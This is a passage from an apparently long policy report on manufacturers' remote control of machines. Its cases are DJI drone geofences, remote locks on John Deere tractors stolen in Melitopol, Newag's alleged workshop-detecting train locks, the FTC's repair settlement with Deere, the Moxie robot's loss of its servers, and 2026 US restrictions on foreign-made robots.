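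Welsh and Schulman disagree about the withdrawal, but both describe a system that worked mainly on inexperienced pilots. The geofences were therefore probably better at preventing accidents than determined misuse, though this conclusion rests on how the system worked and the two men's accounts, not on a measured fall in accidents. The geofences also did not stop some ordinary careless flying. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* describes an earlier Embry-Riddle study that tracked DJI drones in Daytona Beach, Florida, while the blocks were active. In that study, 6.8% of flights went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling, and one came within a quarter of a nautical mile of an airport's approach path.

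A robot vendor could expect a similar result from a simple limit that rarely gets in customers' way. The result may be worse if the limit blocks something customers badly want, because more of them would have a reason to remove it.

### A limit that DJI could withdraw

DJI used the same channel to add the Washington zone in 2015 and to remove hard blocks ten years later. It talked informally with the FAA and European authorities but didn't need anyone's approval. According to Welsh, the regulators' position was that DJI had chosen to impose the restrictions, so it could choose to remove them.

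To remove the limit from a drone, DJI needed its owner to accept the new map. An owner who never did may still have a drone with the old blocks and, because the unlocking service has closed, perhaps no way to lift them. Very few owners would refuse an update that lets them fly in more places, but a vendor trying to restore a strict limit would have a harder time, because owners who disliked it could stay offline.

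Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to remove geofences. Welsh said that customers had been asking DJI to drop them since the early days, and that drivers would switch brands if a carmaker blocked their routes. A vendor that voluntarily restricts its machines has to deal with the complaints, while its competitors can sell unrestricted ones.

A voluntary limit may also make a law seem unnecessary. After several near misses at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled, and Fortune (2015) suggested that this might not matter because the industry seemed willing to address the problem on its own. Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators had held back because most drones already had DJI's geofences. Welsh rejected this, arguing that one manufacturer's precautions are no reason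 to leave the others unregulated. There is no proof that DJI's geofences stopped the bill, but when DJI withdrew them, no US law required a replacement.

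## Remote locks tested by thieves and repairers: John Deere tractors and Newag trains

DJI's geofences mostly stopped pilots who had entered a zone by mistake. More determined people have tested the locks on John Deere farm machines and on trains built by the Polish company Newag. Soldiers stole the farm machines, and a railway operator hired specialists to get its trains running again.

John Deere tractors and Newag trains are expensive, move under their own power and depend on the manufacturer's software. They aren't robots in the usual sense, though Deere & Company, the American company that makes John Deere tractors, also sells equipment that works a field without a farmer present, according to DW. Few robots have been in use long enough, or in large enough numbers, for anyone to have tried this hard to break their locks.

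### The theft in Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, troops emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, according to a CNN report that CTV News republished. They started with two combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million in total. Some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where satellite positioning tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

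CNN's account of the lock relies on one contact in Melitopol, whom it kept anonymous for their safety. CNN didn't identify who sent the command or explain how the lock worked. The Washington Times (2022) wrote that the dealership had powered the machines down, while LADbible (2022) credited John Deere itself. Both were retelling CNN's story, and neither appears to have had separate evidence.

DW found some independent support. Agrotek had described the thefts on Facebook, and the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also stolen, commented there that the machines had a remote lock that stopped them from working. Väderstad may have meant only its own equipment.

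| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million | CNN's contact; the dealer's posts also describe thefts |
| Some machines reached Chechnya | CNN's contact, citing position tracking |
| A remote lock stopped the harvesters from starting | CNN's contact, and perhaps Väderstad's comment |
| The dealer sent the command | The Washington Times' retelling |
| Deere sent the command | LADbible's retelling |
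| The lock held permanently | None |

It matters whether the dealer or Deere sent the command, because the dealer would have been locking its own unsold stock, while Deere would have been disabling someone else's goods. Few people would object in this case, but DW notes that some critics worry the vehicles could be disabled for any reason.

Nobody seems to have reported how long the lock lasted, though the dealer lost the machines regardless. CNN's contact said the thieves appeared to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and DW reports that some experts thought they could succeed. The evidence therefore suggests only that a remote lock can keep thieves from using a machine at first, when they aren't expecting it. The tracking also implies that at least some of the machines were still online during the journey, which a remote lock generally requires.

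### What a locked machine is still worth

"Even if they sell harvesters for spare parts, they will earn some money," CNN's contact said. No one has published an estimate of how much, but that income makes a lock less of a deterrent, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a thief can sell a stolen $300,000 combine for $120,000 if it works or $60,000 as parts, and moving it costs $15,000. Without a lock, the thief makes $105,000. With a lock that nobody can bypass, the thief still makes $45,000. If there is a one in four chance of a bypass, the expected profit is:

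0.25 × $120,000 + 0.75 × $60,000 − $15,000 = $60,000

The lock has cut the profit by more than 40%, but the theft is still profitable. Even a perfect lock would make it unprofitable only if the parts were worth less than the $15,000 cost of transport.

Vendors can reduce the value of some stolen parts by "pairing", which means that a newly installed electronic part needs the vendor's software before it works with the rest of the machine. A stolen controller is worth little to a buyer who can't get the software. Tyres, axles and much of an engine work without pairing. Pairing also affects honest mechanics, who may be unable to fit a used or replacement controller without the vendor's help. The practice was one of those at issue in the American case against Deere.

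A robot also contains valuable parts, such as its motors, batteries and hands. A thief may even be able to get the body working again with another computer and a downloaded control model, as Unitree's programmable robots allow. A lock on only the original computer would then protect one of the robot's cheaper parts.

### Trains that stopped at the wrong workshop

In 2023, passengers in Poland noticed that some of Newag's Impuls regional trains kept breaking down with odd regularity. The trains displayed fault messages and would not move, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). A railway operator sought help from SPS, an independent repair company, and Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

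Dragon Sector found that software in some of the trains immobilised them under certain conditions. One condition was being out of service for too many days. Another was being at an independent workshop, which the software recognised by satellite positioning. The researchers got the trains running again. The stoppages had looked like a series of breakdowns, but the findings led to a dispute over whether Newag had tried to force operators to use its own repair service.

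Newag has denied for years that it programmed its trains to lock after a visit to another company's workshop. Of the two reported conditions for locking, the count of idle days is easier to reconcile with that denial. It could have an innocent purpose, such as forcing an inspection after long storage, and it would lock any train that spent weeks in a workshop, whoever owned the workshop. The list of competitors' locations is much harder to explain, if the researchers read the code correctly. Spider's Web writes that experts have described the locks as deliberate, but it openly sides with the researchers, and its headline accuses Newag of having a nerve.

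Newag has gone to court over the affair:

- In Warsaw it is demanding more than 6.4 million złoty for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition.
- In Gdańsk it is demanding more than 5.1 million złoty for alleged harm to its reputation and other claims connected with the independent repairs.

The defendants include SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector. Newag was still pursuing both lawsuits in March 2026, and the dispute appears unresolved. Poland's competition and consumer office has also opened a preliminary inquiry into Newag's practices.

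Newag also argues that outsiders who interfere with a train's code could endanger passengers. This concern is reasonable in general, since a mistake in brake software could kill people. It would justify checking who changes the software and how well they do it, but not the hidden condition the researchers say they found, which stops a train because of the workshop it is in.

Newag's alleged workshop lock and DJI's geofences both depended on the machine's location, but DJI told pilots where its zones were. An owner who doesn't know a rule exists can't object to it, and might spend months replacing parts that were never faulty. If the researchers are right, the trains stayed locked until the operator paid for expert help, which a large railway can afford more easily than a family with a household robot.

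### What American law lets a repairer do

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, generally forbids bypassing a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work. The software in a tractor is copyrighted, so a farmer who bypassed its lock to repair the tractor could break copyright law without copying anything.

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the US ban on bypassing digital locks every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An exemption has covered farm vehicles since 2015. The current version, which runs until October 2027, lets people bypass a lock on the software of a "lawfully acquired" land vehicle when necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify the vehicle. Another exemption lets people bypass locks to diagnose, maintain or repair devices designed mainly for consumers, but not to change what the devices do.

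A home robot like NEO might count as a consumer device, but Digit fits neither category well. In the 2024 review, supporters of repair asked for a general exemption for commercial and industrial equipment but obtained one only for certain food preparation equipment. A warehouse operator who bypassed a robot's lock to repair it might therefore have less legal protection than a farmer who did the same to a combine.

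The exemptions don't give anyone a general right to sell tools for bypassing locks, nor do they require the manufacturer to help. A farmer whose combine breaks at harvest may have the right to repair its software but no practical way to do it. State laws can go further. A 2023 Colorado law requires manufacturers to provide farmers with manuals, software, tools and parts, while a Minnesota law of the same year exempts farm equipment, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FTC sues Deere & Co. for monopolizing farm-equipment repair market*.

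### The case against Deere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere on 15 January 2025 together with Illinois and Minnesota. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the following month. The lawsuit concerned the only software tool that can perform every electronic repair on Deere's equipment. Deere makes the tool and had given the full version only to its authorised dealers. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged that this raised farmers' repair costs and caused delays, which matter most during planting and harvest.

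Deere failed to have the case dismissed, and the parties announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Stempel (2026) reported in *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* that Deere neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. For ten years, Deere would have to offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms", including those for clearing fault codes, pairing new electronic parts and restarting a machine after an emissions fault has shut it down. When Deere releases a new repair tool to more than half of its American dealers, it would have to offer the tool to owners and independent repairers too.

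The settlement takes full legal effect only when Iain Johnston, a federal judge in Illinois, signs it. The court has yet to give final approval, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2026), and no signature seems to have been announced. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. It called the settlement a formal version of its "ongoing commitment to expanding access", according to Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute* (2026).

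Farmers began filing their own lawsuits against Deere in 2022. Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle them by paying $99 million and providing digital repair tools for ten years. Judge Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on 18 May, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Farmers have until 31 December to claim, and the court has postponed the final hearing from 29 October (Victoria, 2026, *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers*).

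It's unclear how generous the settlement is. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what they were overcharged, compared with a more typical 5% to 15%. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a campaign group's guide for farmers, objects that lawyers could receive up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave at most $48 million for more than 200,000 eligible farmers, or less than $240 each if everybody claimed. Payments also depend only on hours of dealers' labour, not on the cost of parts.

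Access to the tools may be worth more than the money, but so far few people use it. Deere reported about a thousand daily users of its self-repair service, PRO Service, a year after introducing it, according to a Wired article that Tsai also quotes. Many farmers may not know about the service, and others probably prefer to let a dealer do the work.

### The same tool for a mechanic and a thief

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which awaits the judge's signature, would require Deere to let owners and independent repairers disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when needed for a repair. This provision, part of the settlement's list of repair resources, bears directly on the Melitopol case.

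This is because an owner needs some way to start the tractor again if a fault triggers the immobiliser or a mechanic replaces the controller that stores its code. A thief with a locked tractor wants the same thing. The tractor's electronics can't distinguish a farmer's mechanic from a thief, because both connect a computer and send a request to unlock it.

Before the settlement, Deere hindered thieves partly by restricting the full tool to its dealers, so a thief had to find a dishonest dealer or a leaked copy. That wasn't a strong barrier either. DW reports that some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around the repair restrictions, and thieves could presumably get it too. The restriction may have inconvenienced law-abiding repairers more than organised criminals, who have less reason to worry about breaking the licence.

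The alternative is to give the tool to anyone with a legitimate reason and check each request to unlock a machine. The order allows for this, since its list of resources also includes secure logins and confirmation that the user is allowed to see the details of a particular machine, identified by its serial number. If an owner reported a tractor stolen, Deere could refuse to unlock it and still serve every other customer.

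Such a check works best online, and farms often have poor reception. The order therefore also requires Deere to offer offline reprogramming and diagnosis by the end of 2026. A mechanic working offline can't consult an up-to-date list of stolen machines. Deere could make offline permissions expire, as Spot's licence does, but with the same trade-off that a shorter limit stops misuse sooner and strands more honest customers. It could also allow ordinary repairs offline and require a connection only to reset an anti-theft lock, if the judge and the FTC accepted that as equivalent to what dealers get.

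### Who should decide who is authorised?

The vendor is the easiest choice because it built the lock, knows the serial numbers and can answer a request in seconds. But it also earns money from repairs, which gives it a clear incentive to use the lock to protect that income. The FTC accused Deere of using its control of repair tools to keep repair business, and Newag's critics accuse it of doing the same with hidden code. Neither company has admitted this. A vendor may also not know who owns a second-hand machine, or may have closed by the time someone needs an answer.

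A court has no stake in the repair business, and it can hear both sides, demand evidence and make its decision binding. But it is far too slow to decide whether a combine may start the next morning. The FTC's case took almost 18 months to settle, and the farmers who sued in 2022 are still waiting for their money. No Ukrainian court could have helped the dealer in Melitopol while Russian troops were driving away its stock. Courts are better suited to deciding afterwards whether a lock or a refusal was lawful, and to ruling beforehand in disputes that can wait, such as when a vendor wants to disable a machine over a contested bill.

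A regulator can write one rule for thousands of machines and check whether the vendor follows it. Under the order, Deere must report on its compliance every 60 days until it has released all the tools, and annually after that. Officials can inspect its records on five days' notice. If Deere gives most dealers a new tool without offering it to others, it has ten days to explain why. This makes it much harder for Deere to favour its own dealers, and no farmer has to sue.

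Regulators' decisions depend on politics, though. The FTC approved the lawsuit by three votes to two, days before a change of president. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, suspected a partisan motive, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert*. Ferguson (2026), by then the FTC's chairman, supported the settlement and said he had opposed the lawsuit partly because it disrupted negotiations. The outcome might have been different under another chairman. The order also covers only one company's farm equipment in one country, and it expires after ten years, while a tractor can last much longer.

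The owner usually knows best whether a machine is being repaired or has been stolen. The order lets Deere require independent repairers to have the owner's consent before working on a machine, as long as Deere doesn't make consent unreasonably hard to obtain. "Owner" here includes a company that leases the equipment. If a similar rule applied to robots, a warehouse that rented its machines might be able to choose its own repairer, even if the vendor that owned them objected.

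Consent can be "express or implied", which is convenient for a farmer who leaves a tractor at a workshop with a note describing the fault. But implied consent is also easier to fake. The order doesn't specify how to prove ownership, and a used tractor may have been sold several times without Deere knowing. An owner can also be forced to consent. If a dealer's employee in Melitopol had held the only means of unlocking the harvesters, the soldiers could have demanded it at gunpoint.

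Control of a theft lock is probably best divided among the owner, the vendor, a regulator and the courts. The owner should decide who may unlock the machine. The vendor should check and record each request, and add a delay or require a second approval if the owner has reported a theft. A regulator should forbid the vendor from refusing requests for commercial reasons, and a court should settle cases where two people claim the same machine. The Deere order comes fairly close to this, but it largely leaves Deere to decide what proves ownership and how to treat stolen machines.

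The same arrangement wouldn't work for a limit on what a robot may do. An owner wants a theft lock to hold, but may want to remove a task limit. Someone other than the owner has to control that limit, and a repairer hired by the owner shouldn't be able to lift it on request.

Repairers can do their work without that power. The order requires Deere to let repairers reinstall its software and calibrate machines to factory specifications. St. James reports in *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* that the farmers' settlement restricts changes to core software and factory performance settings. A robot vendor could similarly give any competent repairer the means to replace a motor, reset a theft lock and reinstall signed software with its task limits intact. Anyone who went further would be modifying the robot. European law treats modification separately from repair and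 places duties on some of the people who modify machines.

This depends on the vendor describing the limits honestly. If the vendor alone decides what belongs in the factory software, it can add a rule limiting repairs to approved workshops and call it a safety feature. Repairers would then have to reinstall that rule every time they fixed the robot. To prevent this, vendors would have to disclose every condition that can stop a robot, and someone independent would have to check the software against that list. In Poland, researchers checked the trains' software only after the trains had stopped, and Newag then sued the researchers.

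## When the vendor closes: the Moxie companion robot

Deere can check who is asking to unlock a tractor only while Deere is in business. Embodied, the Pasadena, California, company that made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Every Moxie depended on Embodied's servers, so the closure threatened to disable them all at once.

### Who could switch off a Moxie

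Moxie is a battery-powered robot about 35 cm tall, with a screen for a face. Embodied released it in 2020 to help children practise conversation and other social skills, and some parents of autistic children used it as a patient companion. The evidence that such robots work is thin. According to the Russian edition of Inc. magazine (2026), some experiments found better eye contact after sessions with social robots, but reviewers of the research point to small samples.

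Moxie needed a constant connection because it held conversations using a large language model in the cloud, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Around the launch, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot itself. Even so, the robot was useless to a child without the part that ran in the cloud.

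Families could buy a Moxie for $799 or rent one. Embodied's *Moxie Rental Program Agreement Terms and Conditions (“Rental Agreement”)* allowed the company to disable rented robots remotely, whereas Boston Dynamics' lease for Spot contains no explicit right to disable the robot. Under Embodied's agreement, the robot "will be remotely disabled" if the customer's card is declined and they don't supply a valid one within five days. Embodied could also disable the robot if it decided that there might be fraud or other illegal activity, or if a customer cancelled within six months and kept the robot. It could end any rental for any reason on 30 days' notice and disable the robot at that point. A family wrongly suspected of fraud could go to a small claims court, or negotiate for 60 days and then seek arbitration.

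Customers could also rent a Moxie until they owned it. Under Embodied's *Moxie Rental and Ownership Program Agreement (“Rental Ownership Agreement”) Terms and Conditions*, the standard plan was eight payments of $124.99, which came to about $200 more than the cash price. If a customer's card failed and was not replaced within seven days, the agreement allowed Embodied to disable the robot. Ownership passed to the customer with the last payment, but the robot still needed the same servers, so Embodied's own financial trouble threatened even robots that were fully paid for.

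### What Embodied told its customers

In early December 2024, Embodied announced that a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute and that the company couldn't find a replacement. Embodied warned in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days. The robot would lose all its interactive and learning functions, and Embodied saw no way to run them locally. The parent app, guides, repairs, warranties and customer support would also end.

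Embodied offered no refunds. If it sold the company or its assets, it would try to prioritize people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Customers who had borrowed from another company to pay for the robot had to contact the lender. The notice doesn't mention people who were renting from Embodied or paying Embodied in instalments. Someone who joined the eight-payment plan at the start of September would have paid a deposit and about $500 by the time of the notice, but wouldn't yet have owned the robot.

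Embodied added that its terms of service let it end the service at any time without warning and that it was giving notice as a courtesy.

Parents posted videos of their children crying. One hoped that Embodied would allow "a couple days to say goodbye", according to Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review article, excerpted in Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026). *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025), a paper on who should be responsible for children's attachments to such robots, argues that the law lags behind the technology and leaves these products largely unregulated.

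### A replacement server

Owners suggested paying higher fees, buying the company or publishing its code, according to Popular Science. Later in December, a group of former technical staff announced that they would write OpenMoxie, a program that would run on a computer in the owner's home and replace Embodied's servers. They would also publish its source code, according to a letter that OSnews quotes. Inc. credits the project to Justin Beghtol, Embodied's chief technical officer.

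Embodied first released a remote update that made the robots compatible with OpenMoxie. Owners had to install it before Embodied's servers shut down, which would happen no later than 30 January 2025, according to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*. They then set up OpenMoxie and connected their robots to it, in effect taking over control from Embodied.

*What Happens When Robots Die?*, by Six Degrees of Robotics, reports that many owners missed the update. In *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, a guide on a forum for robot owners, Chris says that a new Moxie still in its box probably missed it too. Chris had no suitable computer in January and lost the chance to carry over saved progress. Chris later got two Moxies working, but the animated animal masks had disappeared, and one day a robot wouldn't connect because the computer's network address had changed.

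OpenMoxie also requires the owner to open an account with OpenAI and pay for the language model. The robot therefore still depends on a company's cloud, and presumably could no longer hold a conversation if OpenAI closed the account.

The owner now decides much of what the robot does. Chris could turn off its regular "missions" and leave it in permanent chat, which Embodied hadn't allowed. Embodied's chief executive, Pirjanian, had told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't want people "just haphazardly putting content on the robot", given its work with children. With OpenMoxie, the company can't prevent that. This loss of control over content is probably the most serious loss, because the robot's main activity is talking to children. Embodied released OpenMoxie without support or security patches and made no claim that it complied with consumer protection rules.

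### A new owner, and a second closure

Moxie returned to the market in 2025. The new vendor, Moxie Robots, Inc., led by Kush Taneja, had acquired the rights to the robot, according to what appears to be a copy of its website. The company accepted no liability for Embodied's terms. Embodied had told customers that their data would go to any buyer, but the new company said it had received none, so existing users had to start again with a robot that had no record of them.

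This company closed too. Inc. magazine reports that by August 2026 the company had advised customers to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie. OpenMoxie has therefore outlasted two vendors, though nobody seems to have published how many robots it keeps running.

### Four ways fleet control can end

When a vendor fails, its robots may stop working or keep working without it, or control of them may pass to a buyer or to their owners. Moxie robots have had more than one of the outcomes in this table.

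| Outcome | Example | What happens to the vendor's limits |
|---|---|---|
| The robots stop | Jibo, and Moxies that missed the update | They no longer matter unless someone gets the robot working again |
| The robots carry on without limits or security fixes | No clear case; a Moxie on OpenMoxie comes closest | Cloud rules disappear, while rules stored on the robot may remain |
| A buyer takes over | iRobot, and Moxie in 2025 | The buyer decides |
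| The owners take over | OpenMoxie | Each owner decides |

Jibo was an earlier home robot that danced and played word games. TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?* reports that when the business of Jibo's maker collapsed, the robot itself announced that its servers would shut down. One owner, who had found the robot annoying and was planning to move it to a spare bedroom, was still heartbroken.

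iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. A headline in Fortune assured owners that their vacuums "should still work". iRobot's Chinese manufacturer then acquired the company, according to Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again*. Bankruptcy therefore doesn't have to end fleet control, because someone who buys a whole company would normally get its servers, customer accounts and signing keys as well.

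The signing keys matter most for control because a buyer who has them could add or remove limits, or disable the robots, by remote update. Customers may have no say in who that buyer is. For example, Embodied's rental terms allowed it to transfer the agreement to anyone without telling the customer. The people who wind up an insolvent company generally have to raise money for its creditors, so they may sell the keys to the highest bidder even if another bidder would be more careful.

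Having no buyer can be worse. Robots that require a valid signature can never receive another security fix if someone deletes the only copy of the key. A former employee could also keep a copy and misuse it, and there may be no one left to notice.

### Should a robot stop when its vendor does?

When a vendor designs a robot, it decides whether the robot will need the vendor's servers or permission to keep working. If the robot needs either, thieves and reckless owners can't use it for long after the vendor closes, but honest owners also lose what they paid for. Otherwise, the robot keeps working for everyone, including people who want to misuse it, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous skill or repair a security hole.

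Disabling Moxie when its vendor closed was the wrong choice. A small talking robot can't do much physical harm, so disabling it would prevent little misuse and upset a lot of children. There is a stronger case for disabling a household humanoid like 1X's NEO if it learns to handle knives and hot pans. If 1X closed, no one could block a skill that had started to injure people. A licence that expires, like Spot's, would eventually stop such robots.

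But a robot that stops working when its vendor closes won't necessarily stay stopped. While Embodied was in business, most families had little reason to want different software for their Moxie. Once it closed, the robot was useless without different software, and former employees were willing to write it. If the vendor of a powerful robot designed it to stop completely when the company closed, thousands of honest owners might look for replacement software with none of the old limits, and the vendor could no longer offer them anything safer.

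### Preparing for the vendor's failure

One remedy is escrow, in which the vendor deposits its code and keys with an independent party that releases them if the vendor fails. Six Degrees of Robotics recommends that robot makers arrange this from the start and tell buyers which functions need the cloud. If Moxie's maker had done this, the robot's owners would have depended less on the goodwill of a few engineers.

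Code held in escrow goes out of date unless the vendor updates it with every release, and somebody still has to run the software and pay for it. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* attributes the loss of Moxie to the cost of its cloud language model, an expense that a copy of the code wouldn't have covered.

Releasing the keys is also riskier than releasing the code. If the escrow holder published the signing key, owners could install any software they liked, but an attacker could sign malicious updates for every robot still online. For a robot that could hurt someone, giving the key to a single maintainer with a duty to issue security fixes and keep the task limits would be safer. For a robot like Moxie, the holder could sign one update that lets owners choose their own server, and then destroy the key.

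A vendor could instead promise a minimum period of support. European product law includes such duties, but a promise from an insolvent company is worth little unless someone has set the money aside. If serving one robot cost $5 a month, three years of service would cost $180, or about 23% of Moxie's price, and the vendor would have to put that in a trust its creditors couldn't reach. A start-up short of cash would find this hard, since it probably wants to spend the money on its next product.

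Subscriptions spread the cost over time, and some Moxie owners were willing to pay more. Colin Angle, iRobot's former chief executive, plans to charge a subscription for the pet-like robot he is developing, partly to lower its initial price, according to Semafor. Regular fees help a vendor pay for servers after the sale, but they don't protect customers if the vendor still fails.

The most useful remedy for the owner is probably a reduced offline mode. AppleInsider points out that Moxie had none, not even a standby mode with a few functions. It could have kept some stored stories and games without the language model. A humanoid might keep fetching and tidying but stop cooking, with its collision checks and emergency stop still working. Most owners would have less reason to replace the software on a robot that stayed this useful, and its riskiest skills wouldn't remain available without supervision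 after the vendor closed.

The offline mode must never let a robot do more than the online mode does, or people would disconnect their robots to escape the rules. It can't supply security fixes, though a robot that stays off the internet is harder to attack. The vendor also has to build and test it before the first sale. Embodied released a replacement server within about two months of announcing its closure, but only because some of its staff kept working on it, and every owner still had to install an update in time.

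## The vendor's channel as a security threat: US action against Chinese robots

Embodied's financial failure threatened to stop every Moxie at once. A solvent vendor could also stop its robots on purpose, and so could a government or a criminal who gained control of the vendor's servers and signing keys. American officials cited this danger as a main reason for restricting foreign robots in 2026, mostly with Chinese ones in mind.

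### How someone could misuse the channel

Suppose a hospital runs 40 delivery robots that receive remote updates from a foreign vendor. A valid signature doesn't show that an update is harmless, so the robots would install one that records conversations or makes the robots stop in the corridors, just as they would install a security fix.

A government that can give a vendor orders can use the vendor's access to its robots without breaking into its systems. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep it secret. A Chinese vendor may sincerely promise never to misuse its robots, but its customers can't be sure it would be free to keep that promise.

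Michael Robbins, head of the uncrewed-vehicle trade association AUVSI, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a compromised robot can expose data, as a compromised laptop does, but can also move and "act physically" inside a factory or hospital (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026). He warned that updates or remote access could let robots disrupt the places where they work.

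The evidence for this is very uneven. Every vendor that sends remote updates has the basic capability, and an inspection can prove it. Researchers have also found weaknesses that would let outsiders in. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two that the US government cites. One was a flaw that let a remote attacker take over certain humanoids and spread the compromise to others nearby. The other was a reported backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, though a backdoor may be either deliberate or a maintenance tool left in by mistake. *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that outsiders have also gained access to some robot vendors' cloud services, and in one case in 2026 could reach thousands of machines.

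There is much less evidence of hostile use. None of the robot cases that Squire Patton Boggs lists involves a government stopping or commandeering a fleet. The closest example concerns power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. After a commercial dispute with a distributor, a non-US manufacturer remotely disabled inverters it had already sold. No state seems to have been involved, but the case shows that a vendor might disable machines it no longer owns.

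### What a test of Chinese buses found

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined the capability in 2025. It took new electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and three-year-old buses from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, the Associated Press reported.

Yutong had remote access to its buses for software updates and diagnostics. Ruter said Yutong could use this access to reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. The Dutch buses couldn't receive remote updates.

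The test didn't show that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way, or that the Chinese government had asked it to. Ruter also didn't find that Yutong could steer the buses remotely, and the buses' cameras weren't connected to the internet. The comparison with VDL is weak evidence about Chinese and European manufacturers in general, because a new bus of any make is more likely to accept remote updates than an older one.

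Ruter did not withdraw the buses, but it promised stricter security requirements for future purchases and firewalls to keep control of the buses local. Yutong told The Guardian that it obeyed the law wherever its vehicles ran, and that it stored their data in Germany, encrypted it and used it only for maintenance and improvement. Those assurances about data address the fear of spying but not of a shutdown, since a command to stop a bus doesn't depend on where Yutong stores the data.

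### What the American measures cover

Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment for sale in the United States, took up four main measures in 2026. Only the FCC's was clearly in force by early December.

| Measure | What it restricts | Main exemptions | Robots already in use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase, use and funding of ground robots from companies tied to adversaries such as China | Security research, investigations and disconnected robots, at four departments | Agencies must stop using them a year after enactment | Apparently still in committee |
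| GUARD Act | New authorisations for humanoids, robot dogs and their control software from countries of concern | Products that a security agency clears | No direct ban on use | Apparently still in committee, though the House put part of it in the defence bill |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Military purchase, lease and use of humanoids linked to foreign adversaries | Commercial sales are outside its scope | The military could not operate them | Passed the House in July, with no final law apparent |
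| FCC listing | New models of mobile ground robot produced in any foreign country | Models or classes that the Pentagon approves | Owners may keep using them | In force since 28 July |

Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced the first bill on 26 March, and Elise Stefanik followed with a House version a week later. The House text, the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would also prohibit using federal grants to buy or operate the robots, starting a year after enactment. A university laboratory could keep a Chinese humanoid it had bought for research but couldn't use federal grant money to run it.

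The bill exempts the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice from the ban in two main cases, provided that using the robot is in the national interest. They may use a robot solely for purposes such as cybersecurity research or criminal investigations, or they may use one that can no longer exchange data with the foreign company and that the agency head judges to pose no cybersecurity risk. Reuters (2026) reported these as a single exemption for research on disconnected robots, but they are alternatives in the bill.

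The *GUARD Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on 3 June, would affect private buyers. National security agencies would have a year to decide whether humanoids and robot dogs from countries of concern pose an unacceptable risk. If they made no decision, the FCC would have to put all these robots on its Covered List, which blocks new equipment authorisations. The bill also covers companies that license technology to or from Chinese ones, but it does not cover companies in allied countries simply because they are foreign.

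On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill, which included part of the GUARD Act. Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, describes Section 163 as limiting military use but not commercial sales. The bill would also require the Pentagon to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). The House and Senate still had to agree on one text, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that they were negotiating.

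### A ban based on where the robot was made

Six days after the House vote, without waiting for a new law, the FCC (2026) put "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" on the Covered List, along with connected power inverters. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had decided that they posed an unacceptable risk, and the law required the FCC to follow that decision.

Besides humanoids and robot dogs, the rule covers any mobile ground robot that weighs over 4.4 pounds, including its docking station, and has sensors, a network connection, and navigation or remote-control software. This can include robot vacuum cleaners. The rule excludes road and rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

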